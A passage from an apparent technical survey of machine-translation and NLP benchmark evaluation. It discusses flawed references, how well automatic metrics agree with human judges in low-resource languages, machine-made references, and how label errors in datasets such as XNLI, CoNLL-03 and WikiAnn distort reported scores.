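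Normalisation does not help when the reference and the output use different words. *Thakaa at AlexandriaX-2026* (2026), on translation into Arabic dialects, reports that making the final punctuation uniform raised the score by only 0.24 points, from 31.79 to 32.03. In an analysis of an earlier version of the model, 50.0% of the reference words matched the output exactly, less than 10% differed in spelling or attached particles, and 39.2% were different words. Many of these were synonyms, such as *lāzim* and *darūrī* for "must", but only native speakers could judge how many were mistakes.

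### Names copied from the English

Taguchi and colleagues tested how many points a system can get just by copying English names. They had a language model list the names in each FLORES+ sentence and scored the list as the translation, adding the word "dummy" fifty times to avoid the brevity penalty. Across the languages with a Latin alphabet, these fake translations had an average BLEU of 0.29, which the paper calls non-trivial.

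The average of 0.29 must be on a scale from 0 to 100, which is also what the scoring formula in the paper's appendix gives. On a scale from 0 to 1, it would equal 29 out of 100, which is implausible given the padding. Every output contains fifty filler words, so at least 21 copied words would have to match before 29% of the output's words occurred in the reference, and the English sentences average 21 words in total. On the 0-to-100 scale, a sentence with a single matching one-word name scores about 0.7 and a sentence without names scores 0, so an average near zero is expected.

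This does not show that names are harmless, because the padding also dilutes them. In a real 21-word translation, two correctly copied names are nearly a tenth of the words, and they help form longer matches when the words around them are right. Deleting the names from real systems' outputs and from the references, then rescoring, would show how much the names contribute.

### Training on natural Jinghpaw

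Taguchi and colleagues' other experiment bears on whether FLORES+ penalises a system for learning good Jinghpaw. They started from NLLB, Meta's translation model for 200 languages, and trained it further on folktales and histories from the PARADISEC archive, example sentences from a dictionary, and filtered sentence pairs from the web. They then tested it on FLORES+, on PARADISEC stories held back from training, and on 222 lines of dialogue from a Jinghpaw reader. These are the BLEU scores for the larger version of the model, with 1.3 billion parameters:

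| Test set | Into English, before | Into English, after | Into Jinghpaw, before | Into Jinghpaw, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLORES+ devtest | 13.95 | 4.87 | 10.97 | 3.60 |
| PARADISEC stories | 2.29 | 13.40 | 4.15 | 12.78 |
| Dialogue | 16.66 | 22.44 | 16.95 | 23.01 |

The paper presents the drop on FLORES+ as a sign of domain mismatch, and then raises the question of what a good score means when the references are as questionable as the Jinghpaw ones. On this reading, the model learned real Jinghpaw and lost points because the references are faulty.

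A change of subject matter would produce the same drop even if the references were flawless. A model trained further on one kind of text often gets much worse at the kind it handled before, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. *Domain Adaptation and Multi-Domain Adaptation for Neural Machine Translation* (2021) describes the loss as sometimes extreme. *Domain adapted machine translation* (2024) says that the loss is especially visible in BLEU and that earlier work did not separate worse translation from a change in vocabulary alone. Folktales differ greatly from news, science for children and travel advice. Even without further training, scores vary a good deal with subject matter. A Yorùbá model that Adelani and colleagues trained on religious text scored 11.3 BLEU on a book and 4.9 on computing texts.

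Comparing the two directions of translation partly tests whether faulty references caused the drop. When the model translates into English, the reference is the original English sentence, which has no translation errors, and the doubtful Jinghpaw is the input. If faulty references were the cause, the drop should be much larger into Jinghpaw, but it was about two thirds in both directions. Faulty references therefore cannot be the main cause of the drop into English. Faulty input could still contribute, since a model trained on natural Jinghpaw may translate garbled sentences less well than a model trained on similar ones.

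The large gain on the PARADISEC stories is weak evidence that the model's Jinghpaw improved in general, because the training and test sentences come from the same collection. The dialogue gain is better evidence because none of those lines were in the training data, though 222 lines make a small test. The further training probably improved the model's everyday Jinghpaw but worsened its handling of news and technical vocabulary.

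The annotator's corrections to the first 50 dev sentences would allow a direct test of the paper's interpretation. Both versions of the model could translate those sentences into Jinghpaw, and the translations could be scored against the old and the corrected references. If bad references were lowering the retrained model's score, the corrections would raise it more than they raised the original model's.

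## Do automatic metrics still agree with human judges in low-resource languages?

A faulty reference can lower every system's BLEU score and still leave the systems in the right order, so a drop in scores does not show that a metric has failed. Researchers judge a metric by whether it orders translations as competent readers do. They collect human ratings for a set of translations, run the metric on the same set, and calculate how closely its scores agree with the ratings.

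### Measuring agreement

Kendall's tau measures agreement by counting pairs. Suppose readers rank four systems A, B, C, D from best to worst, and a metric ranks them B, A, C, D. Four systems make six pairs. The metric orders five of them as the readers do and reverses A and B:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in the opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}} = \frac{5-1}{6} = 0.67$$

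Identical rankings have a τ of 1, opposite rankings have −1, and random rankings average 0. If there are no ties, the share of pairs in the right order is (1 + τ)/2, which is five sixths here. Other studies use Pearson correlation, which measures how close the points lie to a straight line, or Spearman correlation, which is Pearson calculated on ranks.

The example compares whole systems, each scored on the entire test set. Researchers also compare translations of a single sentence, which is much harder for a metric because its errors don't average out over many sentences. For 22 English–German systems, *BLEU might be Guilty but References are not Innocent* reports a tau of 0.72 between BLEU and human ratings, so BLEU ordered about 86% of the system pairs correctly. Zouhar and Bojar (2024), in *Quality and Quantity of Machine Translation References for Automatic Metrics*, tested BLEU on pairs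 of Czech translations of the same English sentence, using only pairs that raters had scored more than 25 points apart out of 100. BLEU's tau was about 0.1, so it ordered about 55% of the pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing.

A researcher choosing between two systems needs a metric that agrees with human judges about whole systems, while one looking for bad translations in a file needs agreement about each segment (usually one sentence). System-level agreement is easier to achieve than it looks. The 22 German systems ranged from poor to very good, so a metric that can tell the worst from the best ranks most pairs of systems correctly.

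Human ratings also contain errors, which limit how well any metric can agree with them. If two annotators' scores correlate at r and their mistakes are independent, a perfect metric would correlate with either annotator at √r. When r = 0.25, that limit is 0.5, and averaging the scores of four such annotators raises it to about 0.76.

Automatic metrics probably can't agree with human judges as closely in low-resource languages, because the judges agree less with each other. For *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026) had two professional annotators mark errors in each translation across 70 language pairs. The annotators agreed much less on low-resource pairs. Even for English–German and Chinese–English, where the team used older public ratings, the agreement coefficient was well below 0.667, the usual minimum for tentative conclusions.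 A weak correlation between a metric and human scores in Hausa may therefore be due to a poor metric or to unreliable human scores.

### How good does the reference have to be?

Zouhar and Bojar used four human translations of the same English news text into Czech. Two came from standard agencies and one from a better agency. Translation scholars wrote the fourth, which was the most expensive. The cheapest seems to have been mostly edited output from one of the competing systems. The table shows the sentence-level tau between each metric and human ratings, with each translation as the reference.

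| Metric | Worst agency | Second agency | Better agency | Translation scholars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| chrF | 0.090 | 0.125 | 0.128 | 0.123 |
| BLEU | 0.082 | 0.103 | 0.109 | 0.103 |
| COMET, 2020 version | 0.172 | 0.176 | 0.185 | 0.181 |
| COMET, 2022 version | 0.189 | 0.195 | 0.191 | 0.192 |
| Average of six metrics | 0.129 | 0.141 | 0.154 | 0.147 |

Replacing the worst reference with the best raised the average by 0.025, so the metrics ordered about one more pair in eighty correctly. Switching from BLEU to the 2022 COMET raised it about four times as much, whichever reference was used. A version of the 2020 COMET that takes no reference scored 0.171, practically the same as the ordinary version with the worst reference, so that reference did little to help the metric.

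The scholars' translation read best but was not the most useful reference. The scholars had restructured many sentences to sound like natural Czech, and the systems' outputs followed the English more closely, so the metrics found fewer matches. Zouhar and Bojar expect such references to work better as systems learn to write more naturally.

Correcting a reference helped most when the original was poor. Edits by professional translators raised the average tau by 0.025 on the worst version, but by only 0.004 on the better agency's version. Laypeople who knew both languages raised it by 0.019 on the worst version, which is encouraging for volunteer projects like the one that corrected the four African languages in FLORES. BLEU scores fell after the corrections, from 37.1 to 31.0 with the better agency's text, even though scores against the corrected text agreed slightly better with human raters.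 A lower score against a revised reference therefore doesn't show that the revision was bad.

Using several references per sentence helped more than using a single excellent one. Averaging each metric's scores over all four translations gave a tau of 0.166, and adding references kept helping up to about seven. For a low-resource language with a small budget, it is probably better to buy two or three ordinary translations than one exceptional one, though this result comes from Czech, which has plenty of competent translators.

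*BLEU might be Guilty but References are not Innocent* seems to contradict the result for the scholars' Czech translation, where free wording hurt slightly. Raters gave the ordinary German reference 85.3 out of 100 for accuracy and the freely paraphrased one 81.8, yet the paraphrase raised BLEU's tau from 0.72 to 0.79, which puts about eight more of the 231 pairs of systems in the right order.

The likely reason is that the German test compared whole systems and the Czech test single sentences. A freely worded reference shares fewer words with any output, which makes single-sentence scores noisier. Over the 1,997 sentences of the German test, this noise mostly averages out. Averaging does not remove the advantage that an ordinary reference gives to literal translations, but paraphrasing the reference reduced it.

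Kanojia, Lo and colleagues (2026), in *In the Blind*, cite a 2020 paper by Mathur and colleagues that found only minimal differences in metrics' correlation with human judgments when reference quality varied. The strongest evidence against this is in Freitag, Mathur and colleagues (2023), *Results of WMT23 Metrics Shared Task*. Professional translators marked errors in both the Chinese–English reference and the competing systems' translations. The reference averaged 4.83 penalty points per segment and the best system 2.10. Eleven of the fifteen systems had fewer errors than the reference used to grade them.

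The team then built a better reference by taking the translation with the fewest errors for each of the 1,177 rated sentences. Its average penalty was 0.66. Every metric that uses a reference then agreed better with the human ratings, at both the sentence and system level. The old reference was still the best translation for 209 sentences, so its quality varied even though one translator had written all of it.

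Freitag and colleagues did the same for English–German, where the human reference was already better than every system. The penalty fell from 2.96 to 0.87, but agreement by segment hardly changed, and agreement by system rose for some metrics and fell for others. Better references therefore made a large difference only where the old reference was worse than the systems. This would explain why reference quality mattered less in the 2000s, as Zouhar and Bojar note, since systems then were much worse than human translators.

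A flawed reference can therefore stop being useful as systems improve. The faulty Jinghpaw text in FLORES+ may be adequate for showing that one very weak system is better than another, but once systems translate better than the agency did, they will lose points for it when scored against that text. Freitag and colleagues caution that their method for building a better reference needs human ratings of the systems' outputs, and it favours systems that resemble the ones it chose from.

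### Hebrew, and why most of the evidence comes from elsewhere

The 2023 competition also included Hebrew–English, which its organizers chose as the low-resource pair. Here are the Pearson correlations between four metrics and human ratings. GEMBA-MQM, a prompt that makes GPT-4 mark errors, and CometKiwi both work without a reference.

| Metric | By system: English–German | By system: Hebrew–English | By system: Chinese–English | By segment: English–German | By segment: Hebrew–English | By segment: Chinese–English |
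|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.917 | 0.769 | 0.734 | 0.192 | 0.220 | 0.119 |
| COMET | 0.990 | 0.940 | 0.898 | 0.432 | 0.401 | 0.396 |
| CometKiwi | 0.946 | 0.860 | 0.963 | 0.475 | 0.387 | 0.442 |
| GEMBA-MQM | 0.993 | 0.939 | 0.991 | 0.502 | 0.401 | 0.449 |

In Chinese, the two metrics that use a reference translation had lower system-level correlations with human judges than in German, while the two that don't use one kept their high correlations. A bad reference would produce this pattern. In Hebrew, system-level correlations fell for all four metrics, including the two that never used the reference. The Hebrew references were also not obviously bad, since annotators found fewer errors in the one they rated than in any system's output. The competition organizers suspected that this reference was an edited machine translation and had the metrics use the other one.

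Freitag and colleagues say the reason for the Hebrew drop is unclear. One possible reason is that the Hebrew systems were close in quality, and small differences are harder for both metrics and annotators to judge correctly. Their average penalties ran from 1.33 to 3.79, compared with 3.72 to 14.23 for English–German, though the German segments were whole paragraphs and had room for more errors. The Hebrew annotators also came from a different company, which used its own list of error types. None of these factors is specific to Hebrew, so the drop is little evidence about low-resource languages as such.

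Hebrew-to-English translation is easy to score automatically because the metric compares English with English, and Hebrew has much more text online than Jinghpaw or Xitsonga. Translation into a low-resource language is harder to score because the metric's underlying language model has to represent text in a language it had little training data for.

Most studies use high-resource languages because this kind of test needs qualified people as well as a test set. Zouhar and Bojar used four human translations and 11 people to rate and edit them, and the 2023 competition employed 18 professional translators for German and Chinese alone. Qualified people are scarce for many of the languages in FLORES, so researchers have measured the effect of doubtful references least in the languages where references are most doubtful.

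This gap matters when someone interprets the size of a gain. Freitag and colleagues calculated how far apart two systems' scores on a metric must be for an 80% chance that annotators would also find a significant difference between the systems. For BLEU, the threshold was 2.2 points in Chinese–English, 3.5 in Hebrew–English and 11 in English–German. Hausa has no such threshold to compare a three-point gain with, and the three known thresholds differ too much to suggest a common rule.

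Metrics can also fail when the systems they score are weak. Researchers usually check metrics on good systems, since those enter competitions. One of the extra test sets in the 2023 competition included deliberately weak systems, and some metrics ranked them in reverse order of quality. Many systems for low-resource languages are about this weak.

### Metrics trained for African languages

COMET was trained on ratings of translations in mostly well-resourced languages, and its underlying language model was trained on few African languages. *AfriMTE and AfriCOMET* (Wang, Adelani and colleagues, 2024) simplified the MQM guidelines so that annotators without long training could follow them, and collected ratings for 13 African languages. The team then built a new COMET on a language model adapted to African languages, trained it on ratings from well-resourced languages, and tested it on the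 African ratings.

AfriCOMET's Spearman correlation with the human scores was 0.441, the highest of any metric in the comparison. If both sets of scores followed a normal distribution, the metric would put about 65% of randomly chosen pairs of translations in the same order as the raters. That is better than chance but far from enough to judge a single translation. The figure also can't be compared with Zouhar and Bojar's taus, because they compared only translations of the same sentence. A correlation over different sentences also rises when a metric gives low scores to sentences that are hard to translate.

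*SSA-COMET* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) replaced ratings borrowed from other languages with more than 60,000 ratings of news sentences translated to or from African languages. It clearly outperformed AfriCOMET and was competitive with the strongest language model in the comparison, particularly in Twi, Luo and Yorùbá. This suggests that the shortage of ratings was a large part of the problem, more than anything about the languages themselves. Collecting ratings on this scale is expensive, and because they all cover news, the results don't establish how well the metric works on conversation or medical text.

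Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* that large language models did very well at ranking systems, but that older metrics that use a reference translation were better at scoring single segments. According to Almaghout and colleagues, these older metrics included ones that count matching words or characters. Reliability across many languages remained a major difficulty in all parts of the 2025 WMT competition.

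Simply counting matches with a reference can work well because even a mediocre reference contains information that a language model may lack in a small language, such as the usual word for a thing. The reference also shows which language the output should be in.

The rules for testing metrics have become stricter. *Hy-MT3* (2026), a technical report on a family of translation models, describes how the 2026 competition scored segment-level metrics on eight priority translation directions, still a very small sample of the world's languages. At the segment level, the organizers correlated the differences between two translations of the same source, so a metric gets no credit for recognizing hard sentences. At the system level, they gave partial credit according to how certain each human ranking was.

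### Does equal quality get an equal score?

A metric may rank Zulu translations well and German translations well, and still be useless for comparing scores between the two languages. This matters because researchers often average a metric over many languages to get one number per system.

Suppose a metric deducts 0.04 for a major error in German but only 0.01 for the same kind of error in Zulu. System X makes one extra major error in every Zulu sentence, and system Y makes one in every second German sentence. Averaged over the two languages, X loses 0.005 and Y loses 0.010. X has the higher average, although it makes twice as many extra errors.

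*XQ-MEval* (2026) is a dataset for detecting whether automatic metrics score equally good translations differently across languages. It contains artificial translations of controlled quality, so that a translation in one language has a counterpart of equal quality in another. *XQ-MEval* tested nine metrics and found that scores differed by language and that averages over languages did not match human judgment. The paper proposes using the dataset to bring each language's scores onto the same distribution. This correction requires translations of known quality in each language, which few low-resource languages have.

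Real translations show similar differences. For each paragraph in a set of human-rated translations from 2025, Kanojia and colleagues picked the translation that people had rated highest and ran several metrics on it. The best Czech–German translations averaged 98.7 out of 100 from human raters and 0.550 from CometKiwi, while the best English–Estonian ones averaged 88.9 and 0.697, the highest CometKiwi score for any of the seven pairs. MetricX, another neural metric, predicts an error score from 0 to 25 and matched the human ranking, with 3.98 for German and 8.26 for Estonian.

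Different people rated each pair, so the human scores are not strictly comparable, and the texts also differed. But a gap of 0.147 in the wrong direction is large on a scale from 0 to 1, and an average of CometKiwi scores over these languages would mostly reflect the metric's biases.

The metrics were also poor at telling good translations apart within one language. Among the best-rated translations, the Pearson correlation with human scores was near zero for CometKiwi (0.071) and 0.495 for MetricX. Across all the rated translations, each metric ranked pairs of individual translations the same way people did only 56% to 58% of the time.

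### References made by machine

The 2026 WMT translation competition had no human-written references for ten language pairs, so Kanojia and colleagues generated references by machine for those ten and six others. Seven models translated 3,277 documents under several prompts, for 26 combinations of model and prompt. Reference-free metrics scored every candidate translation, and a program kept one per document.

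The first version of the program ranked the candidates by MetricX and by CometKiwi and kept the one with the best average rank. The team then ran a language identifier, which guesses what language a text is in, on the selected candidates. It flagged 154 of them as in the wrong language.

| Target language | Documents | Wrong language | What the program had chosen instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belarusian | 198 | 63 | 50 Ukrainian, 13 Russian |
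| Kazakh | 198 | 54 | 51 Russian, 3 others |
| Armenian | 198 | 14 | 13 Russian, 1 other |

In nine of the remaining 23 cases, the identifier mistook correct Indonesian for Malay, so the true total is about 145. Kazakh is a Turkic language unrelated to Russian, and Armenian has its own alphabet, so similarity between languages cannot be the whole explanation. In each case a neighbouring language has far more training data. Some models could not write Kazakh or Armenian properly, so the candidates included text in the wrong language, and the metrics gave that text the best scores.

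A model translated one of the documents, a transcript of a film scene, into fluent Russian instead of Kazakh. MetricX gave the Russian 1.65 and the best Kazakh version 2.58, where lower is better, and the other metrics also gave the Russian a better score. Nothing in the metrics' input specified Kazakh. Metrics that compare an output with a Kazakh reference are much less likely to make this mistake, since Russian and Kazakh sentences share few words. Almaghout and colleagues found that language models acting as judges also often fail to flag text in the wrong language or variety.

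Choosing the candidate that most resembled the others reduced the number only from 154 to 87, because several models had made the same mistake and their Russian translations supported one another. The team therefore changed the score itself. For a candidate c:

$$F(c) = \frac{\mu - m(c)}{\sigma} - \lambda\, p(c)$$

Here m(c) is the candidate's MetricX score, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores of all candidates for that document, so the first term is how much better than average the candidate is. If the identifier assigns the text to the wrong language, p(c) is its confidence in that guess, from 0 to 1. Otherwise the second term is zero. The team set λ to 3.

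For the film scene, μ was 8.42 and σ was 8.21. Before the penalty, the Russian version scored 0.82 and the Kazakh one 0.71. The identifier was fully confident that the first was Russian, so the penalty lowered its score to −2.18 and the program chose the Kazakh version. Overall, the program chose 162 wrong-language documents with λ = 0, 18 with λ = 0.5 and none with λ = 3. The average MetricX score got worse by only about 0.05, because the wrong-language texts had scored slightly better than the right ones.

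The penalty depends on the identifier's accuracy, and it lowered the scores of correct Indonesian translations that the identifier had mislabelled as Malay. The identifier also covers 97 languages, fewer than half of the 204 entries in FLORES-200, and its scores cannot help with languages outside that set. Other identifiers cover more languages, but they have to distinguish languages such as Moroccan and Standard Arabic, which even the FLORES translators sometimes failed to keep separate.

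Human judges in the competition later rated the chosen translations from 0 to 100. The Armenian translations scored 1.2 points below the average of six strong systems and the Kazakh ones 3.1 below, among the smallest gaps of all 16 pairs. The penalty had shifted selection in both languages towards the strongest general models, which write them properly. Belarusian was 9.0 points below, even after the translations in the wrong language were gone.

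The team also tested whether the machine-made references rank systems correctly, by scoring each system with chrF against them and comparing the ranking with the one from human ratings. They ranked 30 systems on 1,363 segments that also had a human translation from scratch. The tau was 0.83 with the machine-made references and 0.82 with the human ones, a difference of about two of the 435 system pairs. For practical purposes, the machine-made references ranked the systems as well as the human ones, even though human raters scored them lower as translations (78.0 points against 83.7). This fits the finding that Kanojia and colleagues attribute to Mathur and colleagues.

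The comparison covers only the six pairs that had human references: English into German, Estonian, Icelandic and Japanese, Czech into German, and Chinese into Japanese. The metrics had not widely chosen the wrong language in any of these pairs. Over all 16 pairs and 38 systems the tau was 0.63, but it is unknown what tau human references would have given. The comparison also used only chrF, and a neural metric might behave differently with references that neural metrics helped to choose.

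GPT-5.5 had the highest chrF of any system, at 64.0, but people ranked it eighth. It had also written 23% of the references, which gave it the same advantage a translation engine has when a translator edits its output into a reference. This advantage was not apparent from the tau of 0.83, because one misplaced system changes the order of only a few pairs.

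## How do wrong labels change a reported accuracy?

A system that wrote some of the references scores too high against them, and wrong labels can favour a model in much the same way. Take a test in which a model assigns each Hausa news story to a topic, and a program counts how often its answer equals the label. Let *e* be the share of items with a wrong label and *a* the model's accuracy on the correctly labelled items. On the mislabelled items, the model earns a point only by giving the same wrong answer as the label. If it does this at rate *q*, its reported accuracy is

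$$\text{reported accuracy} = (1-e)\,a + e\,q$$

A model that never makes a mistake has a = 1 and q = 0, so it scores 1 − e. If 10% of the labels are wrong, this model scores 90%, and a model can score above 90% only by matching some of the wrong labels.

Now suppose model A is better than model B on the correctly labelled items. B still gets the higher score when

$$e\,(q_B - q_A) > (1-e)\,(a_A - a_B)$$

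The left side is what B gains by agreeing with wrong labels more often, and the right side is what A gains by being right more often. With e = 0.10:

| Model | a | q | From correct labels | From wrong labels | Reported accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.92 | 0.02 | 0.9 × 0.92 = 0.828 | 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.002 | 83.0% |
| B | 0.88 | 0.60 | 0.9 × 0.88 = 0.792 | 0.1 × 0.60 = 0.060 | 85.2% |

Model B scores 2.2 points higher than model A, even though B is the worse model. With these values of *a* and *q*, B outscores A once more than about 6.5% of the labels are wrong. If the test has only two possible answers, a model that doesn't repeat a wrong label must be right, so with corrected labels A would score 92.6% and B 83.2%.

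The effect of wrong labels on a score depends partly on *q*, the chance that a model's answer matches a label that is wrong. Suppose a test has three categories, 10% of its labels are wrong, and models A and B have true accuracies (*a*) of 92% and 88%. If the labels' mistakes and the models' mistakes are both split evenly between the two wrong categories, *q* is half of 1 − *a*, which is 0.04 for A and 0.06 for B. The scores are then 83.2% and 79.8%. A's lead shrinks from 4 points to 3.4, but the order would reverse only if more than two thirds of the labels were wrong.

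A simulation in *XL-SafetyBench* (2026), a test of language models' safety and cultural sensitivity, fits this. Its labels are a judge's verdicts on the models' replies. In 1,000 runs with randomly flipped verdicts, the model rankings stayed close to the original, with average Spearman correlations between 0.933 and 0.975. As the paper points out, this result doesn't rule out systematic bias, since random flips don't give any model a higher *q* than the others.

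Wrong labels also account for a larger share of errors as models improve. Annotators disputed 9 of the 322 items in part of *PolyRoute* (2026), a classification test in twelve languages. Two of the best system's 11 errors were on these items, compared with at most 9 of a weak system's 125.

### An early count of wrong labels

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, checked ten widely used test sets, of which six contained images, one sound and three English text. A program flagged items where a trained model confidently disagreed with the label, and five crowd workers reviewed each flagged item, or a sample of them in the two largest sets. A label counted as wrong if fewer than three workers supported it. The workers confirmed about half of the flagged errors, which put the average error rate across the ten sets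 at 3.3% or more. The error rates in the text sets were 1.09% for newsgroup posts, 2.90% for film reviews and 3.90% for Amazon reviews.

Correcting the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, left the overall ranking of 34 models practically unchanged but greatly changed their ranking on the mislabelled photographs alone. On those photographs, NASNet, a large network, matched the original wrong labels more often than any other model but came 29th against the corrected ones. ResNet-18, a small network, went from last on the original labels to first on the corrected ones. Matching the wrong labels raised NASNet's overall accuracy only slightly because only 2.9% of the photographs had a clear correction.

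Part of this reversal comes from how the team chose the photographs. ResNet-50 flagged them, and a photograph entered the comparison only if the workers preferred ResNet-50's answer to the label. This favours ResNet-50 and its relatives, including ResNet-18. But on a second image set, a smaller network also beat a larger one of the same family, so the selection probably doesn't explain all of the reversal.

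### Labels carried over from English

Translated benchmarks usually keep the labels of the original. In XNLI (Conneau, Lample and colleagues, 2018), a model reads a pair of sentences and decides whether the first (the premise) implies the second (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither. The three labels are entailment, contradiction and neutral. Professionals translated 7,500 English pairs into 14 languages, including Hindi, Swahili and Urdu, and every translation kept its English label. The translators worked on the two sentences of a pair separately and did not know the label.

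In one English example, the premise calls something "a pretty scary day", the hypothesis is "It was a relaxing day", and the label is contradiction. The Urdu premise describes a beautiful day instead. A model that answers "neutral" is right about the Urdu, but the scoring program counts an error because the label is still contradiction.

In *Translation Errors Significantly Impact Low-Resource Languages in Cross-Lingual Learning*, Agrawal, Fazili and Jyothi (2024) measured how often this happens by having native speakers label 200 random pairs in each of three languages, with no overlap between the samples. They did the same for 200 pairs that Google had translated from English into Hindi and Urdu. They also tested XLM-R, a multilingual model trained for this task only on English pairs.

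| | English | Hindi | Urdu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inherited labels recovered, human translation | 90.5% (original text) | 66.5% | 60% |
| Inherited labels recovered, Google translation | – | 80% | 71% |
| Agreement between two annotators (kappa) | 0.64 | 0.43 | 0.37 |
| XLM-R accuracy, human translation | 89.3% (original text) | 77.2% | 74.0% |
| XLM-R accuracy, Google translation | – | 82.1% | 81.8% |

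Kappa is 0 when annotators agree no more often than chance would produce and 1 when they always agree.

Many of the 40% of Urdu pairs with disputed labels are probably pairs on which careful readers differ, rather than mislabelled ones. If all 40% were mislabelled, a perfect model would score 60%, yet XLM-R scored 74.0%. Even if XLM-R were as accurate on the correctly labelled Urdu pairs as it is in English, it would have to repeat the wrong label on about half of the others, which is hard to believe of a model that never trained on Urdu labels. The low kappa also supports this explanation. Most disagreements were between "neutral" and one of the other two labels, because a strict reader wants the premise to state every detail of the hypothesis and a lenient one doesn't.

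The comparison between human and machine translation is better evidence, since Urdu readers judged Urdu text in both cases. Annotators recovered the original label 11 percentage points more often from Google's Urdu translations than from the professional ones, and 13.5 points more often from its Hindi translations, so the professional translations probably made about one label in ten wrong. Each sample had only 200 pairs, so each difference is uncertain by about nine points either way.

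XLM-R's scores support the same conclusion. Its Urdu accuracy was 15.3 points below its English accuracy on the human translations but only 7.5 points below on Google's. In French, where the human translators did better work, switching to Google's version raised accuracy by just 1.8 points.

Some of this advantage may come from Google's literal style. *Translation Artifacts in Cross-lingual Transfer Learning* (Artetxe, Labaka and Agirre, 2020) shows that models tend to predict "entailment" when the two sentences share many words. A translator who handles the sentences separately may choose different words for the same thing, which reduces the overlap. XLM-R predicted "entailment" for 32.4% of the English pairs but only 27.0% of the translated ones, although a third of the pairs have that label in every language.

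The team then trained XLM-R on English paraphrases, made by translating the training pairs into Finnish and back. The share of "entailment" answers on translated pairs rose to 33.1%, and average accuracy over all 15 languages rose from 81.0% to 83.2%. On 2,490 new pairs that Spanish speakers wrote in Spanish, the same training gave no gain (81.0% before, 80.8% after). The experiment shows that separate translation can lower *a* while every label still fits. It doesn't show that labels were wrong, because nobody relabelled any XNLI pairs for it.

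Mistranslated maths and knowledge questions also distort reported accuracy. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (2026) estimates that models would score noticeably higher without translation errors, but that their ranking would barely change. These are predictions from a statistical model, and the paper's ranking analysis did not rescore the models on corrected questions.

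### Names that nobody marked

Named entity recognition, the task of finding names in a text and sorting them into types such as person, place and organization, has a different scoring rule. The usual measure is F1:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Precision is the share of the model's names that match the labels, and recall is the share of the labelled names that the model found. Suppose a text contains 100 names and the annotators overlooked 20 of them. A model that finds all 100 has a precision of 80% and a recall of 100%, so its F1, the harmonic mean of the two, is 88.9. A model that finds only the 80 labelled names has an F1 of 100.

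The best-known dataset for named entity recognition is CoNLL-03, a collection of English and German news articles. *NOISEBENCH* (Merdjanovska, Aynetdinov and Akbik, 2024) compared the original labels of the CoNLL-03 training articles with later corrected ones and found an error share of 5.5% in English and 16.2% in German. The error share is 100 minus the F1 between the two sets of labels, so it is not quite the same as *e* in the accuracy formula.

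The German figure makes the annotators look more careless than they were. Most of the changes concern the "miscellaneous" type, and the most notable was to stop labeling adjectives formed from names as entities. Merdjanovska and colleagues note that this could be seen as a change in the guidelines. In English, 74% of the errors were real names labeled with the wrong type.

In their main experiment, they trained the same model on several versions of the English articles and tested it against corrected labels. With corrected training labels, its F1 was 94.0. Randomly placed errors at a rate of 5.9% had almost no effect, giving an F1 of 93.7, but the annotators' own errors, at a rate of 5.5%, lowered it to 89.8. Human mistakes follow patterns that a model learns, such as marking a sports club named after a city as a place. If the same annotators also label the test articles, the model's answers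 are counted as correct when they repeat the annotators' mistakes.

*CleanCoNLL* (Rücker and Akbik, 2023) corrected the English labels, changing 9.4% of those in the test articles. In 47 of 100 apparent errors by a strong model trained and tested on the original labels, the model was right and the label wrong. After the corrections, this fell to 6 in 100. The gap between that model and an older one grew from 1.2 F1 points (93.9 against 92.8) to 2.8 (97.0 against 94.2), so the old labels had hidden more than half of the difference. Some of the increase may come from training, because Rücker and Akbik retrained both models on corrected articles. They also corrected the labels and judged the errors themselves.

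Even experts disagree about which labels are wrong. In *CoNLL#*, Rueda, Álvarez Mellado and Lignos (2024) compared two earlier corrected versions of the English test articles and found 276 words that the versions labelled differently. They sided with one version on 69% of these words, with the other on 27%, and with neither on the rest. A third version changed the labelling rules. The original guidelines label "Japan" as a place in "Japan began the defense of their Asian Cup title", because they count national teams as places and local clubs as organizations. The third version labels both kinds of team as organizations. This is simpler, but a model trained on the original labels loses points for following the original rule.

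### Labels made by a program

WikiAnn covers 282 languages because its makers transferred name labels from English Wikipedia through links between pages, then added more by training a program partly on its own output. For most languages, nobody has labeled names by hand on this scale. Researchers have often used WikiAnn as a benchmark, sometimes without mentioning where the labels came from.

*Toward More Meaningful Resources for Lower-resourced Languages*, by Lignos, Holley and colleagues (2022), objects that a score on WikiAnn shows only how closely a model reproduces the output of the program that labelled the data. Even the English part labels "were promoted" as a place and "range has expanded" as a person. Hundreds of such cases make up less than 1% of the English data, but people seldom make mistakes like these. In the accuracy formula, a model trained on WikiAnn's training data is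 likely to have a high *q*.

The text is also unlike ordinary writing. In Yorùbá, 2,285 of the 3,438 "sentences" consist of a single name. These items give a model no context, so they mostly test whether it has memorized the name or can guess its type from the spelling.

Lignos and colleagues tested how well WikiAnn's automatic labels agree with human ones by adding WikiAnn to the training data of a model for seven African languages, then scoring the model on MasakhaNER, a set of news texts with names marked by people. F1 fell in four languages and rose in three, with an average change of about −0.5. Only the drops in Amharic (1.6 points) and Igbo (0.9) were too large to attribute to chance. The difference between Wikipedia and news could explain some of this, but the experiment provides no evidence that the automatic labels add much to human ones.

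Other automatic sources have similar faults. Half of the 539 Tigrinya names in Wikidata, a public database often used to build name lists, are in Latin letters instead of the language's own script. When Merdjanovska and colleagues had GPT-3.5, a model from 2023, label the CoNLL-03 articles, the error share was 45.6% in English and 54.0% in German. Current models would surely do better, though probably by less in languages with little text. High-resource languages have the problem too. In *WikiNER-fr-gold*, Cao, Béchet and Marteau (2024) revised a fifth of a French name dataset whose makers had never checked its automatic labels by hand.

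### Repairing labels by self-training

Correcting tens of thousands of sentences by hand is expensive, so Ehsan and Solorio (2026), in *A Scalable Framework for Automated NER Annotation Correction in Low-Resource Languages*, tried to fill in missing name labels automatically for Urdu, Sindhi and Western Punjabi (written in the Shahmukhi script).

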